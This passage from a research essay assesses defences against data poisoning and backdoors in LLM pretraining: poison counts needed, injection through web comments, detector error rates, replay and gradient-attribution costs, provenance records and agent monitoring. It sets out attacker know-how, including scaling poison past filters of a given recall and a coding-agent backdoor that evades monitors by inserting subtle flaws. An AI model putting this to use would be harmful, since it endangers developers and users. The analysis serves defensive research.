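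- Both sides pass a basic check. Draganov and colleagues first showed that their filters caught every example of a known attack with an obvious trigger word. An adaptive attack should likewise beat some weaker detector before anyone treats its failure as good news.

Nobody appears to have run a test like this on exact unrolled sensitivity. Optimising poison against it directly would mean differentiating the replay, which would take far more computation than the replay itself. That may deter attackers for now, but it doesn't make the defence secure, because an attacker could optimise against an approximation that takes less computation. An attacker could also produce many sets of poison, train a model on each, and keep the set with the best balance of success and low scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried a simple version of this selection against GAS, and an evaluation of exact sensitivity should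 include a stronger one.

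## Detection in pretraining corpora: rare poison, error rates and cost

In most tests of poison detectors, researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of a training set of at most tens of thousands of examples. A pretraining corpus can have hundreds of millions of documents, and an attacker may need to control only a few hundred of them. A detector that works well in those tests can be nearly useless on a pretraining corpus, and running it may take more computation than training the model.

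### How many documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports on 72 language models trained from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through each model's training data. The largest models had 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

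With 100 documents, the attack failed. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and the researchers also tested a second one, switching from English to German, by resuming training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The success rate declined slowly when training continued on clean text. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate training steps on poison to learn the behaviour.

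Harder behaviours seem to require much more poison. The main experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, which made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The poison taught an agent that uses the command line to download and run the attacker's program. It worked best when the documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a software update note saying that a certain file path calls for the download command. After clean post-training, this version succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, which had four billion parameters. Poison made of sample conversations demonstrating the behaviour succeeded on only 3.2%.

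Those percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The average success rate per attempt could be as low as 8% and still give 92.7%. This measure makes sense for an agent that will encounter the trigger many times, but it can't be compared with attack success rates from single attempts.

The researchers also tried smaller amounts of poison, with a rare string as the trigger. At 2,500 documents, the agent still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again over 32 attempts, compared with 20% at the full amount. This figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the result shows little more than that a trace of the backdoor can survive. They did not test smaller amounts with the file-path trigger, which was far more effective at the full amount. Success with that trigger rose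 with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. No one knows how many documents an attacker would need to plant such a backdoor in a much larger model.

### Getting poison into the corpus

Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on this text, and users could then get around its safety training.

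Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poisoning through comments on other people's web pages, which almost anyone can post. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and replaced real comments in the saved copies with poisoned ones. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filtering steps used to build an open training corpus.

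| Step | Share of pages that pass |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider posting on that scale feasible if it is automated. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would have to try only about 6,300, provided that the sites published the comments and the crawler visited those pages. The experiment only altered saved copies of pages, so it couldn't measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove.

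However, 250 comments contain about a thirtieth as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments, since the comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that this little text is enough to poison a model.

The poison's content and placement also affect whether it reaches the training data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Poison in automated advertisements never reached the corpus because the extracted text doesn't include it.

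They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on question-and-answer poison that favoured one company over a rival. The models came to prefer the attacker's company, but instruction tuning weakened the preference, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. This is the opposite of the trend for the command-line agents. The two studies differ in the behaviour, the amount of poison and the post-training, so it's hard to say which is the better guide to a frontier model.

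### What a 0.1% false positive rate means

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector catches 225 of the poisoned documents and misses 25. It also flags about 100,000 clean documents, so only 0.22% of the flagged documents are poisoned. The same detector would look quite good on a fine-tuning set.

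| Documents in the training set | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 225 | 69% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 225 | 18% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 225 | 0.22% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 225 | 0.02% |

A developer who is willing to delete every flagged document unread can tolerate low precision, because this removes only 0.1% of the corpus. At the 8–10% false positive rate that GradSentry had on one dataset, the loss would be around ten million documents. Low precision is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether there was an attack. A corpus without any poison would also produce about 100,000 flags, and that number varies by a few hundred through chance alone, which is enough to hide an extra 225 flags. Reading all the flagged documents at one minute each would take one person about ten months.

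For half of the flagged documents to be poison at the same recall, the developer would need a false positive rate of about two in a million. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents both followed normal distributions with the same spread, their averages would have to be 5.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 4.4 for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Real scores are likely to be harder to separate, because a web corpus contains many garbled and repetitive pages that can get extreme scores for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

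The flagged documents are still a much better place to search than the whole corpus, because poison is about 900 times as common among them. If the poisoned documents share a rare trigger, it will appear in 225 of the flagged documents, and the developer might find it by looking for strings that are far more common in those documents than in the rest of the corpus. A trigger like an ordinary file path would be harder to find this way.

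The 25 documents that the detector misses would probably not be enough for the gibberish backdoor, since 100 weren't. But an attacker who expects 90% recall can plant 2,500 documents and get 250 through. In general, the attacker has to divide the number of documents needed by the share that the detector misses, which means planting 100 times as many at 99% recall and 1,000 times as many at 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that, for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the attacker would need to poison only 0.00029% of the tokens even against a filter with 99.9% recall.

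The paper on agentic backdoors concludes from similar considerations that filters need near-perfect recall. That is right if the filter is the only defence, but a filter with 99% recall would still be worth having. It would raise the number of comments needed in the calculation above from 6,300 to 630,000, and website owners are more likely to notice a campaign of that size.

### How much exact replay costs

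Ilyas and Engstrom write that one MAGIC measurement takes $T + T \log T$ training steps for a run of $T$ steps. The base of the logarithm is $k$, the number of segments in REPLAY, which Engstrom and colleagues leave to the user. With $k = 2$, measuring a run of a million steps takes about 21 million steps. The table applies the formulas from Engstrom and colleagues to a million steps of training an eight-billion-parameter model with Adam, where each saved state takes 96 gigabytes.

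| Segments ($k$) | Training steps, in multiples of the original run | Saved states | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 40 | 4 TB |
| 10 | 7 | 60 | 6 TB |
| 100 | 4 | 300 | 29 TB |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2,000 | 192 TB |
| Save every state | 1 | 1,000,000 | 96,000 TB |

A developer who can train such a model can probably afford 29 terabytes of storage, so the estimate of 21 is far too high. Differentiating backwards through each step adds computation, bringing the total for $k = 100$ to perhaps five or six times the compute used for training.

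Chen and colleagues, who developed MAGE and SPELL, describe the compute needed for a replay as "comparable to that of training itself". This is compatible with the formula if "comparable" means within a small factor. Ilyas and Engstrom measured it at three to five times the compute of training, on runs short enough for the logarithm to stay small. If pretraining occupied a cluster for three months, one measurement would occupy it for well over a year. MAGE and SPELL reduce the number of replays but not the compute each one needs.

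The scores may also be wrong, because Lee and colleagues found that their validity depends on the training recipe. A developer who chose a recipe without replay in mind could run the whole calculation and get poor scores. For now, replaying a whole pretraining run looks impractical.

### Storing a compressed gradient for every document

Comparing gradients at the final checkpoint takes about as much computation as one training run, no matter how many outputs the developer wants to trace. Running a separate replay for each of 100 suspicious outputs would take 300 to 500 times as much computation as training, even at the rates measured on short runs.

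Storing a full gradient for every document is difficult because each one takes 32 gigabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model, and a corpus may have hundreds of millions of documents. A random projection solves this by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix, which turns it into a much shorter list of numbers. Two gradients that point in similar directions still point in roughly similar directions after projection.

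Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for a complete pretraining corpus. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, and scored every passage with a method called TrackStar:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage at the final checkpoint.
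2. Divide each component by its typical size, which the optimiser already tracks during training.
3. Project the result down to 65,536 numbers.
4. Shrink the directions in which gradients are usually large. The researchers estimate these mostly from questions of the same kind as the one they are tracing, so that passages don't score highly just for sharing the questions' wording.
5. Scale the vector to length 1 and save it.

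To trace an output, the program applies the same steps to the output's gradient and takes the dot product of the result with each saved vector. The index of saved vectors took up 87 terabytes, within a factor of three of the size of the $k = 100$ replay's saved states, but the program can use it to trace thousands of outputs.

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on about 5,400 factual prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", using it to look for the passages behind each answer. They measured how close to the top a passage stating the fact ranked, using the mean reciprocal rank (1 if such a passage always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second). They also measured how much the answer's probability rose after one more training step on a single passage, averaged over the ten top-ranked passages.

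| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in the top ten | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matching words) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko (comparing text embeddings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradients, raw product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradients, direction only | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The raw product of two gradients, which is essentially TracIn with a single checkpoint, found almost nothing, because long irrelevant passages have large gradients and ranked above the rest. Small tests would not have revealed this kind of problem. On a related task, the attribution method TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with 300 candidate sentences per question and 0.001 with 19.6 million. Most of the detectors discussed for poisoned fine-tuning data have only been tested on the equivalent of the smaller set.

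Nobody tested TrackStar on poison. Its results on facts give some idea of what to expect, because a fact that appears in a few hundred passages is about as rare as the poison in the gibberish experiments. For facts with 100 to 1,000 appearances, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. If poison behaved the same way, a defender with one triggered output would find several poisoned documents by reading the top ten. But facts that the model learned early and thoroughly were harder to trace, probably because their gradients had shrunk by the end of training. A strong backdoor would be harder to trace for the same reason.

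Word matching did better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, and it needs no gradients. A defender who has seen an agent download a program from a strange address should therefore start by searching the corpus for that address. TrackStar would be more useful when the poison never states the behaviour, as in *Winter Soldier*.

### Scores that need no measurement

A defender who has never seen the backdoor fire might hope for a score that doesn't depend on any particular output. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, propose one. They ask how far each example moved the model towards its own final parameters. A training step from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ contributes

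$$\|\theta_T - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta_T - \theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

where $\theta_T$ stands for the final parameters. If example $i$ supplies the part $\delta_i$ of the whole step $\Delta$, its share of this contribution is

$$2\,\delta_i^\top(\theta_T - \theta_t) - \delta_i^\top \Delta$$

The first term is large when the example moves the model towards its final state, and the second lowers the score when that movement is large. A developer with saved checkpoints can estimate the score without retraining by treating every example seen between two checkpoints as if the model had seen it at the earlier one.

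Nishida and colleagues applied the score to open models with up to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens with 154 checkpoints. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, while science and computing contributed relatively more later. They checked the checkpoint estimate against the exact score only on the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. The rank correlation between the two was 0.59 early in training and 0.95 late in training.

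They did not test the score on poison either, and their sample would probably have contained none. They scored about 1,000 examples from each interval between checkpoints, or roughly one in a thousand. If the training data had contained 250 poisoned documents, the sample would have included 0.24 of them on average.

Scoring every example would fix that, but I doubt—

given how the score is defined—that it would single out the poison. The final parameters include whatever the backdoor changed, so steps on poisoned examples should point partly towards them, but so do steps on most ordinary examples. The distance also adds up over billions of parameters, and a backdoor may change only a small part of it.

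### Searching in stages

Since accurate methods are expensive and cheap ones are inaccurate, a developer could apply them in order. A fast filter would discard most of the corpus as harmless, approximate influence scores would narrow down the remainder, and the most careful method would examine the last few suspects. With invented but fairly generous error rates, the search for 250 documents among 100 million could go like this:

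| Stage | Recall | False positive rate | Clean documents left | Poisoned documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter | 95% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 238 |
| Approximate scores | 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 214 |
| Careful check | 95% | 5% | 50 | 203 |

After the last stage, 80% of the flagged documents are poisoned, compared with 0.22% for the single detector. However, the search misses 47 poisoned documents instead of 25, because each stage misses some and later stages can't recover them. These figures are based on the assumption that the stages make unrelated mistakes. If several methods tend to miss the same poisoned documents, the later stages will lose fewer of the remaining ones, but if all the methods flag the same clean documents, precision will be much lower.

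The fast filter is probably the weakest stage. It has to rely on a document's text or another feature that is quick to compute, and attackers have the most practice at imitating those. The rule-stating documents in the agentic experiments read like ordinary technical writing, and the answers in Phantom Transfer passed even a filter built with knowledge of the attack. If the filter misses half the poison, the whole search can find at most the other half. A developer with enough compute to calculate a gradient for every document could skip this stage, as Chang and colleagues did.

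Exact replay is also poorly suited to the last stage, because the compute it needs depends on the length of the training run and hardly changes with the number of suspects. Narrowing 100 million documents down to 1,000 therefore saves almost no compute. Replaying a short window is feasible, but if 250 documents are scattered over a million steps, a window of 100 steps contains only 0.025 of them on average. The developer can at least use the suspects to choose which windows to replay.

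Another option is to train an earlier checkpoint for a few hundred steps on a group of similar suspect examples mixed with clean text, and see whether the bad behaviour appears. The language-switching experiments suggest this could work, because the model learned that backdoor within 300 steps of resumed training. It would be less reliable for a behaviour that emerges only after post-training.

The second stage works only if the developer has a triggered output or a good guess at the attacker's goal.

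Whether such a search is worth running depends on the alternatives. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that attribution should have to beat simpler ways of selecting data when both use the same total computation, including the computation for attribution itself. Their subject is choosing useful training data, but the same comparison would suit poison detection. A developer could instead use the computation for 100 million gradients on a much better text classifier, and no experiment shows which would catch more poison.

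Matlin and colleagues also point out that a ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it, but a property that explains the ranking can carry over to new data. For poison, that property might be a trigger or a source. Once a compute-intensive search has found it, searching for the trigger text or blocking the source website can keep the same attack out of the next corpus with very little compute.

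Developers can also check a filter's recall by planting harmless imitations of known attacks and counting how many it catches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this as a test for sabotaged filters. If the filter catches all 300 planted documents, its recall on similar documents is probably at least 99%, but this result is little evidence of its recall on kinds of poison the developer hasn't thought of.

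### Records of where the data came from

Provenance records let developers judge documents together when their individual scores are too weak. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording every document's web address and collection time, each change made by filtering or rewriting, and, for synthetic text, the model that wrote it. They also recommend tamper-evident storage. If one document turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find everything else from the same source, or add up the influence scores for each source.

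Comments weaken this approach because attackers can use them to put poison on hundreds of respectable websites unconnected to them. The developer would have to record which part of a page each passage came from, as well as the website, or remove comment sections during text extraction and lose some useful text.

Exact replay also needs records of the training run, including the order of the data. Storing the order as a list of example numbers would take only about eight gigabytes for a million steps of 1,024 examples each. Banerjee and Aarne consider a much fuller record, with parameters, gradients and optimiser states at every step, and expect storage to become a major bottleneck. They also note that large training runs are usually not deterministic, so an auditor who gets a different result can't easily tell tampering from ordinary variation.

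If someone falsifies the list, replay will attribute the poison's influence to innocent documents. A developer can guard against this by restarting training from one checkpoint, following the list, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. The two should match exactly if the run is deterministic. Checking only a few intervals would take little compute but could easily miss 250 poisoned documents. An insider who can change both the list and the checkpoints could also defeat the test. A perfect match shows only that the records describe the run accurately, so the data could still be poisoned.

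### Watching what the deployed model does

The paper on agentic backdoors describes monitoring the deployed agent as more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Whatever the trigger was, the agent had to run a command to do harm. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, check commands with a classifier, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. None of this requires knowing the trigger, which especially helps when the trigger is an ordinary file path that the developer couldn't remove from users' requests anyway.

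Monitors also make mistakes, but after a false alarm here, a user only has to spend a few seconds confirming. A correct alarm gives the developer a triggered output, the measurement that a search of the training data lacked. The developer can then search the corpus for the command, compare gradients if that fails, and use the provenance records to find related documents.

However, downloading and running an unknown program is easy to recognise. A backdoored coding agent could instead add a slightly different security flaw to each program it writes. Writing code is the agent's job, so a monitor could not block that action and would have to find the flaws. The agentic experiments did not include this kind of backdoor, and it is still unknown whether poisoned pretraining data could plant one that lasts.
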